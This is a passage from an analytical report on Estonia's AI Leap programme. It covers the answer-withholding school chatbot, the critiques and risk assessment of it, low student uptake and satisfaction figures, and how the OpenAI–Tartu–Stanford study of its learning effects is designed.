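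Visak's comparison also depends on the app replacing ordinary chatbots. Sikkut made a similar assumption when he said AI Leap would not make children use their devices more. If students open the app when a teacher tells them to and keep using ChatGPT for homework, their total use of AI goes up. Some students also had no habit of learning with AI to correct. In the 2024 survey, 9.3 percent of upper secondary students said they did not use AI for learning, which would be about 1,900 of the 20,000 students in the first year. The number had probably fallen by 2026, but the state was introducing AI as a learning tool to those who still did not use it that way.

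### The economic aim

The programme grew out of concern about the economy as well as homework. In his Independence Day speech of February 2025 (*Alar Karis*), President Karis said that Estonia produces half as much value per worker as the United States and must become more productive. He traced AI Leap to a meeting with the founders of Estonia's most successful start-ups, where someone suggested giving every pupil unlimited access to the newest and best AI models. He said that a smart nation "does not delegate thinking to machines", but he did not mention a chatbot that holds back answers. Kristina Kallas, the education minister, also ties Estonia's competitiveness to how well it prepares young people for AI, according to estonia.ee.

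Karis also told Davies he was concerned that if AI tools do not work well in Estonian, young people will switch to English and eventually start thinking in it. A national programme gives Estonia a reason and some leverage to press for tools that work better in Estonian.

The economic aim fits the original idea of unlimited access better than it fits the learning app. An employee who needs a report by noon has good reason to have a chatbot write it, and must be able to give clear instructions and catch mistakes. The app offers less practice in those skills than ordinary ChatGPT does. Viik argues that the advantage in future jobs will go to those who use AI the smartest, not the most, and a student who has learned to plan and check her own work may well be one of them. This remains a hope, because the first students to have used the app in class will not finish school until spring 2027, and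 any effect on Estonian productivity would take years longer to appear.

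## The case for caution

Two 2026 works from the University of Tartu set out the main reasons for caution. In an essay, Maris Männiste and Andra Siibak doubt that schools' problems need a technological answer. In a risk assessment, the university's Centre for Ethics accepts AI Leap on the condition that educational goals guide the technology. Siibak, a professor of media studies, worked on both.

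### Doubts about a technological answer

*Tehisintellekt hariduses* (Männiste and Siibak, 2026), an essay for the Estonian parliament's journal, treats AI in schools as a case of technological solutionism, the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the habit of casting social problems as technical ones. Männiste and Siibak wrote it after students had received the learning app, but they discuss AI in schools generally and never mention AI Leap.

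Männiste and Siibak argue that software cannot remove the deeper problems of a school system, such as scarce resources and inequality. Advocates present AI as a possible solution to almost any classroom problem and a way to give each student a personal education. But a new tool can even draw attention away from the deeper problems, Männiste and Siibak argue, because the school appears to be doing something. They also warn that responsibility for education is gradually passing to technology companies.

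Männiste and Siibak's best example is students' lack of time. According to the EU Kids Online survey, children use generative AI mainly to get back free time from schoolwork, in weeks that teachers, parents and coaches have already filled with deadlines. Männiste and Siibak therefore see the chatbot as a way of coping with overload. They argue that if it compensates for a problem the school system itself created, it hides that problem without solving it.

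This part of the essay applies most directly to AI Leap. The learning app responds with questions, so homework probably takes longer with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. Students who turned to a chatbot because they lacked time would have the same homework and a slower chatbot. The survey covered younger students than those who have the app, and 17-year-olds may have other motives. But Visak has also said that students will look for shortcuts as long as grades matter most. The programme tries to address this by training teachers as well as supplying the app, but that reduces overload only if the teachers then set different homework.

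### Data, and who gets a say

The essay then discusses datafication, the collection of data on potentially every part of teaching, learning and school management. Students do their work on platforms owned by Google and Microsoft, and some schools also track behaviour with apps, cameras and sensors. Students have no real way to refuse. Männiste and Siibak argue that such data are not neutral, because people decide what to record and how to interpret it.

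The essay gives two examples from the pandemic. Some schools used software that monitored students during online exams at home, analysing their eye movements, background noise and computer use. In the United Kingdom, an algorithm set final exam grades in 2020 from schools' earlier results and statistical models. It lowered 36 percent of grades and did most harm to disadvantaged students at state schools. (The essay puts this at about 15,000 students, which is far too few because it implies a year group of about 42,000.) The students had little say in the decision and faced a complicated appeals process.

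The learning app does not set exam grades or watch students at home, and teachers cannot simply open a student's conversations. The research on the app is a closer parallel, as OpenAI's automated graders search de-identified conversations for signs of learning. Estonian students therefore both use the system and supply data about it, which is how Männiste and Siibak describe children's position more generally.

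The two researchers also say that adults seldom ask children what they think. Of 30 AI frameworks that international organisations published between 2018 and mid-2023, only 13 mentioned children's rights. They write that there has been almost no discussion in Estonia of how AI in education affects those rights or of what young people think about it. They want policymakers to recognise children's right to be heard as well as their need for protection.

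AI Leap has consulted students, but mostly after the main decisions. About 900 students tried the app in autumn 2025, when Estonia had already promised it to a whole age group. They could influence how the app asked questions but had little say in whether the country should adopt it. Since then, the foundation has surveyed students and run a student programme that is open to sceptics. One participant wrote in Õpetajate Leht that they joined out of distrust, having noticed more and more AI-written texts at a school speech contest in 2024. They wanted to find out whether the initiative was good for Estonia.

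Students can also decline the app by not opening their accounts. As long as teachers do not make the app compulsory, this gives students more choice than they have over a platform on which the school sets all its work. By May 2026, more than a third of those invited had not opened an account, although some may not have known how.

### An alternative short of a ban

Visak challenges critics to say how they would ban chatbots, but Männiste and Siibak do not propose a ban. They are sceptical even of smartphone bans in schools, which they think lack convincing evidence and can harm children's rights.

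Männiste and Siibak would start with a clearer framework of rules based on rights. A study they draw on found that 435 of 475 Estonian schools restricted smartphones in their written rules, while only 13 had clear rules on AI, particularly chatbots. Without clear rules, what students could do with a chatbot depended on the teacher, according to interviews with 16 Estonian AI users aged 13 to 17. Männiste and Siibak also want decision-makers to weigh the risks thoroughly before choosing an outside supplier, because schools find it hard to give up a technology once they depend on it. They say schools should teach students to think critically about AI but need not always be the first to adopt it, and that education should not become "one big sandbox" (a place where developers test products before release).

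Rules are a real but incomplete alternative to the app. They could make teachers' expectations consistent, and a school could write them without buying anything. But they would have little effect on a student working alone at home with ordinary ChatGPT, which is the situation that worries Visak. Männiste and Siibak also admit that schools have an understandable reason to wait, since there is little research on which uses of AI are safe and educationally sensible. That lack of research counts against giving a new app to 20,000 students at once. Estonia could have written the rules, trained the teachers and kept the app in a limited number of schools for a year. The essay therefore makes a stronger case for a slower rollout than against giving students a guided chatbot at all.

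### The risk assessment

The AI Leap Foundation commissioned the second work, a risk assessment of the app and the wider programme. According to AI Leap's overview, the working group started on 22 January 2026, within days of the launch for students, and finished on 30 June. The foundation announced the results on 17 September, after the second school year had begun. The assessment could therefore help shape the expansion, but it came too late to inform the decision to give the first students access.

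The working group studied the app and the programme's documents and interviewed key people involved in AI Leap. For each risk, the experts considered its possible causes and consequences and its effect on educational goals and ethical values. They then described existing and additional measures to reduce the risk and named who should carry them out. Because this method relies on expert judgement, it can show how something might go wrong but not how often it does, and AI Leap stresses that the harms will not necessarily occur. Unless the "key people" included students, the method also repeats the omission Siibak criticises in her essay.

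The assessment identifies 12 risks in three groups. AI Leap numbers them by group, not by likelihood or severity.

| Group | Risk | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Educational | Goals of Estonian education | The app and programme do too little for the agreed goals and students' wider development |
| Educational | Academic integrity | Assessment becomes less reliable and honest learning suffers |
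| Educational | Learning relationship | Teachers lose some of their leading role and their connection with students |
| Educational | Teachers' capacity for change | Teachers feel overworked and tired of change |
| Educational | School responsibility | Schools lack the means to meet their legal duties |
| Societal | Estonian culture | The app is too weakly rooted in Estonian language, culture and teaching materials |
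| Societal | Value drift | An outside supplier's app passes on values that conflict with Estonia's |
| Societal | Alienation | Students treat AI as a person and withdraw from people |
| Technology and governance | Data breach | Outsiders obtain users' data, or someone misuses it |
| Technology and governance | Cost growth | A supplier raises its price beyond what the state can easily afford |
| Technology and governance | Operational continuity | A service fails and disrupts schooling |
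| Technology and governance | Domestic solution | A home-built app is worse or less secure than a foreign one |

The list doesn't include inequality as a separate risk, even though AI Leap bases its case partly on the danger that weak learners will fall further behind. The working group may have counted it under educational goals.

The experts' central conclusion is that AI can do a great deal for Estonian schools if they base their use of it on educational goals. Their first recommendation is that Estonia judge the app by whether it supports students' all-round development, deep learning, teachers' professionalism, and the values and goals of Estonian education. They also recommend looking at AI Leap as a whole, including teaching, school culture and human relationships as well as software. Because AI changes quickly, they want regular reviews of the risks, the measures against them and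 the programme's effects.

In Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), a press release, the foundation's communications manager, Visak, replied that AI Leap was already working to reduce several of the risks. He pointed to teacher training, subject-specific materials and learning circles, and to work with the Institute of the Estonian Language on how well the models suit Estonian language and culture. He said the aim was to help teachers, students and parents make informed choices, including when not to use AI. These measures address the risks, but only results in schools can show whether they work.

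### How independent the assessment is

The foundation commissioned the assessment and calls it independent. The authors come from outside the foundation, but some have other connections to the programme. The Centre for Ethics is part of the University of Tartu, whose researchers helped adapt the app and lead the study of its effects.

Margit Sutrop, who heads the centre and led the work with the AI ethics specialist Katrin Laas-Mikko, had earlier helped to prepare the programme's legal basis. Minutes from the Riigikogu (2025), Estonia's parliament, list her as a member of its Cultural Affairs Committee on 4 November 2025. The minutes don't give members' occupations, but the professor was a member of parliament at the time. The committee was discussing a clause that would let schools process students' personal data when using AI applications in teaching. A ministry official explained that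 one of the clause's conditions matched those for AI Leap's app. Sutrop questioned the clause, then joined the other four members present in accepting it by consensus. One of the 12 risks in the later assessment concerns schools' duties under the law.

The minutes do not suggest that she acted improperly or that her role in parliament influenced the findings. In the committee, she argued for reducing risks and making teachers more aware of them rather than closing off opportunities completely. The assessment takes much the same position, but so do many people who work on AI in education. Her experience in parliament may have helped the group understand the law.

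There are also reasons to trust the assessment. The team included Siibak, who had publicly criticised the rush to put AI into schools, and Henrik Trasberg of the European Commission's AI Office. The first risk it lists is that AI Leap may not do enough for the goals of Estonian education, a criticism that a foundation paying for the assessment would be unlikely to want. The assessment is best treated as a serious review by well-placed Estonian experts. An audit by people with no connection to the university, the foundation or the law would carry more weight, though such people may be hard to find in a country as small as Estonia.

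### The risk of missing education's wider goals

The goals of Estonia's national curriculum go well beyond exam results. They include general competences that students should develop across all subjects, such as learning to learn, communication, and social and civic skills. A student could use the app often and get better marks but still make little progress in some of these.

One risk is that students will use the app passively. The Estonian Human Development Report warns that overreliance on technology may weaken learning habits and critical thinking, leaving students less able to find and analyse knowledge for themselves. The app's questions are meant to prevent this, and its public criteria on planning, errors and reasoning all concern learning to learn.

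The app can do less to teach skills that need other people. Suppose students in a literature class spend a lesson alone in the app, planning essays on the Greek gods. They may leave with better plans, but none of them will have had to defend a view of Hera to a classmate or change it after a good objection. The app could still meet all five of its public criteria in that lesson, because those criteria assess a conversation between one student and a chatbot.

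Visak would leave much of this to teachers. He told Plantera that schools no longer need a teacher to be "an encyclopaedia in front of the classroom", but do need adults who can build young people's social and emotional skills and help them deal with a flood of information. This division of work makes sense if the app leaves more lesson time for discussion. If it takes up that time, teachers will have less of it for the teaching that is supposed to make up for the app's limits.

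The programme's history is a reason to take the assessment's central condition seriously. AI Leap began with the idea of unlimited access to the best models, and Estonian researchers later worked out what the app should teach. The numbers of accounts and monthly users do not measure whether educational goals now come first. Õpetajate Leht's press release mentions regular checks on learning, teachers' work, equality, and Estonian language and culture. Those checks will be effective only if the foundation decides in advance which results would make it change or withdraw the app.

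### The risk of alienation

The alienation risk is that students come to treat AI as a person and then turn away from people. The evidence is better for the first step. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, explain that fluent and seemingly empathetic replies lead people to treat chatbots as social beings, especially when the design suggests warmth and personality. They report some evidence that chatbots briefly relieve loneliness and improve mood, but also cases of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. The paper covers companion apps and general chatbots, so its findings don't show how common such harm would be with a school tutor.

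A good tutor has some of the qualities that critics warn about. The learning app should reassure students who are confused and show interest in how they think. It is available at any hour and always responds patiently. According to Visak, students already use AI tools as they would a diary, and some will probably bring the habit to the school app.

Small changes in wording might reduce the risk. In *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, Hills and Henkel (2026) ask whether the word "I" makes children more likely to form an unhealthy relationship with an educational chatbot. The Estonian team could easily test this by changing the system instructions. Instead of "I'm so glad you told me", the chatbot could say "Many students find this step confusing", which still reassures the student but sounds less like a friend.

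The second step, withdrawal from people, is harder to blame on the app. Most of the invited students did not use it in the month for which Visak gave a figure, and a chatbot that keeps asking about homework is a poor companion. The more likely harm is that students will ask the app for help instead of a classmate or teacher. Teachers cannot see these conversations, so they may not notice that a student is struggling. Sutrop asked in the Riigikogu committee how much learning would fall outside the teacher's support for this reason. The committee's chair, Liina Kersna, answered that this was unavoidable because students had to be able to trust the app.

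Visak told Plantera that people are built to see faces in the clouds and quickly assume that anything that sounds human is human. He said a tired, irritable teacher "probably still loves and cares about you more than" a chatbot does, and he wants students to learn that difference. Teaching this may help students when they use commercial chatbots at home, whose behaviour the foundation does not control. In its own app, the foundation can also change how the chatbot talks.

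## Whether students use it when ordinary chatbots are free

Visak doubted that students would choose a model that asks "annoying questions". Before the launch, he told ERR News that whether they would was one of the biggest questions the foundation was trying to tackle, since students already carried a device that answers everything. Aivo Vaske, an AI expert quoted in the same article, did not oppose the app but was sure it would not replace existing tools. If it did not help directly with homework, he said, students would "just use other models instead".

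The app also arrived late, in January 2026. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) remarks that students had taken up AI years before the AI Leap programme began. Ordinary ChatGPT has a free version, so the app had no price advantage. Four months after the launch, fewer than three in ten of the invited students were using it in a given month.

### From invitation to use

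The roughly 900 students who tried the app in autumn 2025 liked its questions, according to Apolitical, which gives no ratings and does not report how often they used it. Those students were trying something new for a short time, in a small group of schools, and they knew the developers wanted their opinion. Their reaction showed that some teenagers will accept a chatbot that questions them, but not whether a whole age group would use it for everyday homework.

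By March 2026, about six weeks after the national launch, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. That is about 3,800 weekly users, or roughly one in five of the 20,000 eligible students. Apolitical presents these numbers under a heading that describes students as "taking it up".

The foundation's own slides give the fullest count, for May 2026, and compare it with targets. The table shows these figures from TI-Hüpe, with an added column for the share of all invited students.

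| Step | Students | Share of those invited | Foundation's percentage | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 19,674 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Opened an account | 12,417 | 63.1% | 62.4% | 80% |
| Used the app that month | 5,705 | 29.0% | 45.9% of opened accounts | 60% of opened accounts |

The foundation also wanted 80 percent of schools to sign a contract for the student app, and 82 percent, or 130 schools, did. The foundation therefore met both targets that depended on schools and administrators but missed both that depended on students.

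Two of the percentages differ slightly from the counts beside them, though not enough to change the result. Dividing 12,417 by 19,674 gives 63.1 percent, not 62.4. A total of about 19,900 students would give 62.4 percent, so the foundation may have divided by the number of students eligible instead of the number invited. The percentage for schools is also slightly off, since 130 of Estonia's 156 upper secondary schools is 83 percent.

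The change of base in the last row matters more. The foundation divides monthly users by opened accounts, which gives 45.9 percent. This fairly measures whether students who try the app come back to it, but it leaves out the 7,257 invited students who never opened an account. A reader who sees "45.9%" beside "20,000 students" could easily conclude that about 9,000 students were using the app. The foundation's two student targets imply a similar number, since 60 percent of 80 percent is 48 percent of those invited, or about 9,400 students. The actual number of monthly users was about 60 percent of that.

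Some of the shortfall in accounts was probably because the programme launched almost five months late. Students opened about 4,700 accounts between March and May. At that pace, the programme would have reached 80 percent in another two months if the summer holidays had not begun.

Time is a weaker explanation for the shortfall in use. In March, "just under half" of account holders used the app weekly, so the share using it monthly was at least that high and probably higher. By May the monthly share was 45.9 percent, so use had not kept pace with the growth in accounts. If all 3,800 of the weekly users in March were still using the app in May, only about 1,900 of the other 8,600 account holders opened it that month. The keenest students may have signed up first, followed by classmates who opened an account because a teacher told them to. Some early users may also have lost interest.

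### Why access and use are different claims

Public descriptions of the programme often do not distinguish between these steps. GovInsider, drawing on an article published on AI Leap's website on 9 March 2026, wrote that approximately 20,000 students were "participating", and the Irish Examiner used the same word for the first year. In March, however, fewer than four in ten of those students had an account. TI-Hüpe's slides are more precise, describing about 20,000 students "with access to the learning app".

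A student has access once her school signs a contract and the foundation sends her an invitation, even if she never reads the email. To use the app, she has to open the account, remember the app when she has work to do, and choose it over the chatbot she already knows. Nearly all students can therefore have access while most never use the app, and it can affect what they learn only if they use it.

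Even "monthly user" is a weak measure. A student who asked one question during a lesson counts the same as one who studied with the app every evening. The measure also leaves out other tools, so a student who plans an essay with the app and then has ordinary ChatGPT write it still counts as a user.

If Visak's figure of around 90 percent for monthly use of language models still held in May 2026, and 29 percent of invited students used the app, then at least 61 percent were using another chatbot but not the app. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different times and sources.

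A newer survey also points to competition from ordinary chatbots. The youth think tank ThinkYoung surveyed 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, including 500 in Estonia, between mid-April and mid-May 2026. According to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by OpenAI, 79 percent had used AI for homework or assignments. That figure covers all ten countries and any past use, so it is not directly comparable with one month of use in Estonia. But it leaves little doubt that teenagers were willing to use AI for schoolwork during the same weeks when most invited Estonians did not use the app.

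### The survey of 182 students

Students in TI-Hüpe's spring survey rated their satisfaction with the app at 3.07 on a five-point scale, below the foundation's target of 4.2. They rated it 3.21 for helping them learn better and slightly higher for how easy its answers were to follow. All three averages are close to the middle of the scale, so the typical student was lukewarm about the app.

The Net Promoter Score was worse, at −27.5, when the foundation had wanted a score above zero. Companies use this measure to find out whether customers would recommend a product. In its standard form, people rate how likely they are to recommend it from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Scores range from −100 to 100.

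The slides put promoters at 20 percent, from which the rest follows:

20 − detractors = −27.5, so detractors = 47.5 percent.

The remaining 32.5 percent were passives. Among 182 students, that is about 36 promoters, 60 passives and 86 detractors, or more than two detractors for every promoter.

The score is strict by design, counting a student who gives the app 6 out of 10 as a detractor along with one who gives it 0. "47.5 percent detractors" therefore does not mean that nearly half disliked it. Teenagers may also be reluctant to recommend any school software to their friends. The slides give no score from the same students for ordinary ChatGPT, which would have been the most useful comparison.

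A sample of 182 is small, but it is large enough to show that the app missed its targets, provided the students were reasonably typical. If the foundation had picked them at random, the 95 percent margin of error for the Net Promoter Score would be

1.96 × √((0.20 + 0.475 − 0.275²) / 182) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 points either way. The score among all the students it drew from would then lie between roughly −39 and −16, still below zero. The margin for satisfaction depends on how widely the answers varied, which the slides do not give. Even in the most extreme case, with every student answering 1 or 5, it would be about 0.3 points, and the average would stay well below 4.2.

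Selection bias is a bigger problem for the survey than random error. The 182 respondents equal about 3 percent of the app's monthly users, and the slides contain no explanation of how the foundation recruited them. Students who were annoyed with the app may have been more likely to reply, which would make the results too negative. Students who had never opened an account had little to say about the app and were probably missing. If they had stayed away because they disliked the idea, their absence would make the results too positive. The sample is also too small to compare schools or subjects reliably. The survey is still good evidence that the app had not won over its users by spring, though it does not reliably show exactly how they felt.

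The comments explain the middling ratings better than the averages do. One satisfied student compared the app to an assistant teacher and thought it was right not to give answers away. The first complaint the foundation lists is that it "asks too many questions". Some students therefore praised the behaviour that drove others away, which the slides describe as a clash between students' wish for quick answers and the app's educational design.

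Developers can fix the confusion over Estonian replies in foreign-language study without changing the app's purpose. The complaint that "ordinary ChatGPT is better" is harder to address, because the app was built to withhold what many students use ChatGPT for. The foundation acknowledges on the same slide that the free competitor is an important point of comparison.

### What 33 interviews add

The survey does not show whether students who ignored the app had rejected it or barely heard of it. The interviews that found such wide differences between five upper secondary schools help to answer this. Helis Luks, a University of Tartu student who was AI Leap's intern that spring, conducted them and reports in Õpetajate Leht that use varied mainly because students differed in how much they had been told about the app and how interested they were in it.

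This suggests that some students may never have reached the annoying questions, a simpler explanation than the one Visak feared. Some schools had trouble with accounts and passwords, and most schools had no clear view of when and how to use AI. A good introduction in class can solve such problems, but a student who has tried the app and prefers ChatGPT needs a different app or a different kind of homework. The May figures include both kinds of student. Many of the 7,257 who never opened an account cannot have disliked the app from experience. Another 6,712 opened an account but did not use it that month, and most of them had presumably at least seen the app.

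Students who knew the app said it explained things well and made them think, but they criticised its guiding questions as too simple. They also found that it shared the faults of ordinary models, such as "hallucinations", or false statements presented as fact. Some found that the app's practice of withholding answers got them thinking, while others found that it hindered them.

The complaint that the app's questions are too simple is separate from the complaint that there are too many, and it is useful to the developers. A student halfway through a chemistry problem gains nothing from being asked what she knows about metals. Fewer questions would save her some time, but harder questions that built on her work would help her more. To ask them, the app would need to assess better what each student already knows.

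Luks also found that students' attitudes to AI were mostly negative, whatever they used it for. Few were firm supporters, and some feared that AI would make them stupid or make them look unable to cope alone. Some students therefore probably avoided the app because it was AI, and would not have chosen ordinary ChatGPT either.

But students who disapprove of AI often use it anyway. The most common type Luks met was a pragmatic student who wanted results, accepted AI as part of modern life, and trusted its answers but checked them. Ordinary ChatGPT gives such a student an answer to check, whereas the app starts a conversation. The students Luks considered most aware used AI for drafts and structure, which is closer to what the app does well. Luks doubted that the students most at risk, who wanted results and used AI superficially, could recognise false information. On this account, they have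 the least reason to choose a guided chatbot, although they would gain the most from one.

The seven mathematics teachers in Kivi's thesis likewise said that students used AI widely, but often to get to a solution quickly. Samples of 22 students and seven teachers are far too small to show how common each attitude is. Luks was also working for the programme as an intern, but does not seem to have been protecting it, having reported missing passwords and dull questions.

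### What 950 students said about AI at school

In a larger exercise from March to May 2026, AI Leap, the Estonian National Youth Council and the national union of student councils held "world cafés" with 950 upper secondary students in 18 schools. In a world café, small groups discuss set topics at different tables and organisers collect the main points. The topics included loneliness, motivation, attention and creativity, so the students talked more about AI in their lives than about the app.

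Luks managed this project too and described it in Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). Students stressed most often that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates. They also said that people turn to chatbots both for speed and because they are afraid of making mistakes. When others react scornfully to a wrong answer, a chatbot is more pleasant to ask for help because it does not laugh. The students worried that relying on it could weaken their social skills and sense of belonging, and they wanted schools to offer the same freedom to make mistakes.

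Students who are mocked in class when they are confused should be able to ask the learning app for help without ridicule, but they can also do this with ordinary ChatGPT.

Students' comments on homework show a stronger reason to choose ordinary ChatGPT. They said it was unfair when work they had done themselves got a lower grade than a text made with AI. For example, one student might spend half an hour planning an essay on the Greek gods with the app and then write it herself, while a classmate has ChatGPT write the same assignment in a minute. If the teacher can't tell the difference and gives ChatGPT's smoother text the better grade, the first student has probably learned more, but she has spent more time and got a lower grade. Better questions from the app would not change that, because the problem is what the school rewards.

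Participants suggested making homework voluntary and replacing some written work with oral answers. They saw little point in assignments that require facts a chatbot can supply faster, and wanted more analysis and discussion. They also valued AI as a helper that explains a topic at a suitable pace. The app could do this well if students thought understanding the topic was worthwhile.

The discussions had 950 participants, more than five times the number who answered the survey, but they can't be treated as a larger survey because nobody counted votes, students in a group influence one another, and the organisers decided which points to put in the summary. Luks wrote up both the interviews and the discussions, so their agreement is also weaker support than if two researchers had written them up separately. The discussions are most useful for the reasons students gave, above all the link between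 grades and the choice of chatbot, which a satisfaction score would not show.

### Whether low use matters

Apolitical writes that AI Leap lets teachers and students decide how much to use the app and "is not trying to increase usage for its own sake". Visak describes the aim as giving students "a pedagogically guided alternative" to commercial models.

Low use does not necessarily mean the programme is failing. A company that sells a chatbot benefits when people use it more, but a school does not. A student who uses the app for two hard topics a month and does the rest alone may be learning what the programme is meant to teach. Heavy use could be a bad sign if students had begun to need the app for every assignment.

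The foundation's targets show that it still cares about use. Its measures of results, listed on the slide with the May figures, include an 80 percent target for opened accounts and a 60 percent target for monthly use. These targets are consistent with the reply, because using an app once a month is a very low bar and nobody could call it use for its own sake. But the reply cannot excuse the shortfall, because the foundation itself decided how much use would be enough and the programme did not reach that level.

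The app also cannot be an alternative to unguided AI for students who never open it, and most of the invited students did not open it in May.

OpenAI also writes in its November 2026 report, as Park summarises it, that activated accounts, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. By the same reasoning, low use does not show that the app fails to help students learn, because it may work well for the minority who use it. Low use does make the effect harder to detect, since the study of the app covers more than 9,000 students, well above the number who used it in May.

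The same OpenAI report repeats the spring ratings of 3.07 and −27.5, so these figures, though published in November, describe the app before the more flexible version planned for the second year. The programme has grown a great deal since then. If the foundation applied its two student targets to the 58,000 students it expected in 2026/27, it would need about 27,800 monthly users, nearly five times as many as in May. Adding grades and vocational schools will almost automatically raise the number of users, so the share of invited students who use the app each month will better show whether it has become more attractive.

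## Whether a chatbot that holds back answers helps students learn

By December 2026, nobody had published results on whether the learning app helps Estonian students learn. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are studying the question together, but the foundation does not expect their full results until the 2027/28 school year. For now, the evidence comes from trials of other chatbots in other countries. In most of these, steering students away from finished answers raised their later test scores a little, but the two trials closest to the Estonian case had conflicting results.

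### What the Estonian researchers measure

The researchers are studying how the app affects learning and under what conditions, according to Apolitical. They use students' chat logs and standardised tests, and track changes in motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation, a student's ability to plan her own studying and adjust the plan when it isn't working. Under the study's draft consent form, the researchers would link each student's chat logs to other records about that student. Students would also fill in a 45-minute questionnaire on the same traits and their beliefs about learning.

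Linking chat logs to test scores matters because a chat log shows only part of what happened. If a student asks the app about derivatives, answers two of its questions and leaves, she may have understood the topic, or she may have given up and opened ordinary ChatGPT. If she later does well on a mathematics test taken without help, it becomes more likely that she understood. The test score alone would not show whether she had used the app.

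The questionnaire is weaker evidence than the tests. It takes 45 minutes, a whole Estonian lesson, and tired students may stop reading the questions carefully. The app also keeps prompting students to plan and check their work, so after a few months they may describe themselves as better planners even if their planning hasn't improved.

The research plan has changed since the programme began. In October 2025, Visak intended to judge short-term effects from usage patterns and feedback, and long-term effects from evaluations that the ministry would commission with Tartu and Tallinn universities. He hoped that students would become more skilled with AI and that fewer would drop out of upper secondary school. By summer 2026, the foundation's slides listed the study's partners as Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI. Apolitical's list of outcomes doesn't include dropout, which would be a useful measure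 because schools already record it and it doesn't depend on how students assess themselves.

### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI developed its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, a research group on learning. Three of the suite's five parts are programs that find "learning moments" in conversations, score those moments, and follow the same student over time. The other two are the system instructions and a set of standardised tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory. Outside specialists designed the tests, which students take inside ChatGPT before, during and after a period of use.

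OpenAI wants to connect the model's behaviour with students' responses and with later changes in their thinking. The programs that follow students look for five things:

- whether the student or the model is directing the work
- how often and how well the student engages
- whether she keeps going when a task is hard
- how well she plans and checks her work
- how much she remembers from earlier conversations

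Schools or ministries can add exam scores, classroom observations and attendance where they have them.

A student might ask the app for a finished essay on the Greek gods in February, but by May start with her own plan and ask it to find the weak points. The suite would probably record this as better planning, and her planning may have improved. But she may also have discovered that the app helps faster if she types a plan first. Both explanations fit the same conversations, so only work she does without the app can distinguish between them. The standardised tests and exam results are therefore the most valuable part of the study, even though the automatic scoring of conversations is newer and can cover far more material.

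OpenAI also wants to use the results to improve its models. If developers keep rewriting the instructions until the automatic scores go up, the scores will go up whether or not students learn more. Because of these revisions, the app that students used in January may also have behaved differently by May, so the researchers will need a record of which version each student used.

### What the researchers assign by chance

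Apolitical calls the Estonian study a large-scale randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign people or schools by chance to receive something or not, so that they can attribute later differences to it. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that a randomised controlled trial was under way to validate its measurement suite, but it did not say what it was assigning by chance or whether the trial was in Estonia. The draft consent form describes no control group, and few students in the age group lacked access to the app.

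The researchers may be randomly assigning students different versions of the app. For example, one version could explain a topic after two questions and another after five. OpenAI has tested variants this way before, and the design would fit the researchers' interest in the conditions under which the app works. It would show which version teaches better, but not whether either is better than ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot.

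The researchers could also choose classes at random to encourage with an extra lesson on using the app, then compare their test results with those of other classes. This would suit Estonia well, because everyone could keep access and many students had not yet opened an account. There is no public evidence that the researchers are doing this.

Without random assignment, the researchers would have to rely on weaker comparisons. They could compare frequent users with infrequent ones, but the frequent users may have been more motivated from the start. The 12th graders of spring 2026 had no app, but they were older and preparing for final exams. The researchers could also compare the 2027 exam results with those of earlier years, but ordinary chatbots have improved and students may be using them more. Until the researchers publish their design, the term "randomised controlled trial" is not a reason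 to expect an answer to the main question of whether students learn more with the app than without it.

### How many students, and when results are due

OpenAI wrote in March that the suite was being studied with "nearly 20,000" students, but slides from TI-Hüpe, made a few months later, put the number in the research at more than 9,000. The larger figure is close to the number of students the foundation invited to use the app. The smaller one probably counts those who agreed to take part in the research or completed some of it, and it is the better figure for the size of the study.

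Nine thousand students is a large sample, but less than half of those invited. If keener students were more likely to agree to take part, the results may not hold for the rest. The sample must also include many students who rarely used the app, since only 5,705 of all those invited used it in May. Their data are still useful, because the researchers need to know how students do when they have access to the app but don't use it.

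The foundation plans to publish interim results and start a second cycle of the study in 2026/27. In 2027/28 it expects to publish what it calls in its slides the first scientific evidence on AI and learning from a whole population. No interim results were public by early December 2026. OpenAI's November report on education has no measured learning results either, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*.

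The study's timing limits how much it can inform Estonia's own decisions. The foundation has already extended the app to vocational schools and a new group of 10th graders, and it plans to make successful practices part of ordinary schooling in the same year the full results appear.

### OpenAI's part in testing its own product

OpenAI supplies the model, helped design the app and build the measurement suite, and is a partner in the study. *Insights into Estonia's OpenAI rollout* (Busson and Jolie, 2026) introduces Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu as the leader of the scientific team that both oversees and evaluates the project. Researchers at his university also helped adapt the app. Everyone in charge of the study therefore has some reason to hope that the app works, though this doesn't mean that anyone will misreport the results.

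Researchers have practical reasons to include OpenAI, which runs the software that produces the chat logs and can supply several versions of a tutor for them to compare. A study without its help would probably have to rely on tests and questionnaires. OpenAI has also published a disappointing result from its own trial of study mode.

OpenAI has also launched a research network called the Learning Lab, which SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* describes as a way to connect independent researchers with educators, students and software builders. Its founding partners include researchers from Arizona State University, University College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with Bocconi University in Milan, access to ChatGPT improved the work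 of more than 1,000 students on a real assignment, and training in causal reasoning improved it in a different way. But students can do better work with ChatGPT and still learn nothing they could use on their own.

In its November report, OpenAI advised governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto. This is good advice that Estonia could follow. The researchers could publicly name their main outcome measures before they see the data, have people outside the project mark the tests, and disclose any right OpenAI has to review or delay their papers. A group that had not worked on the app could also repeat the analysis.

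### How to read an effect size

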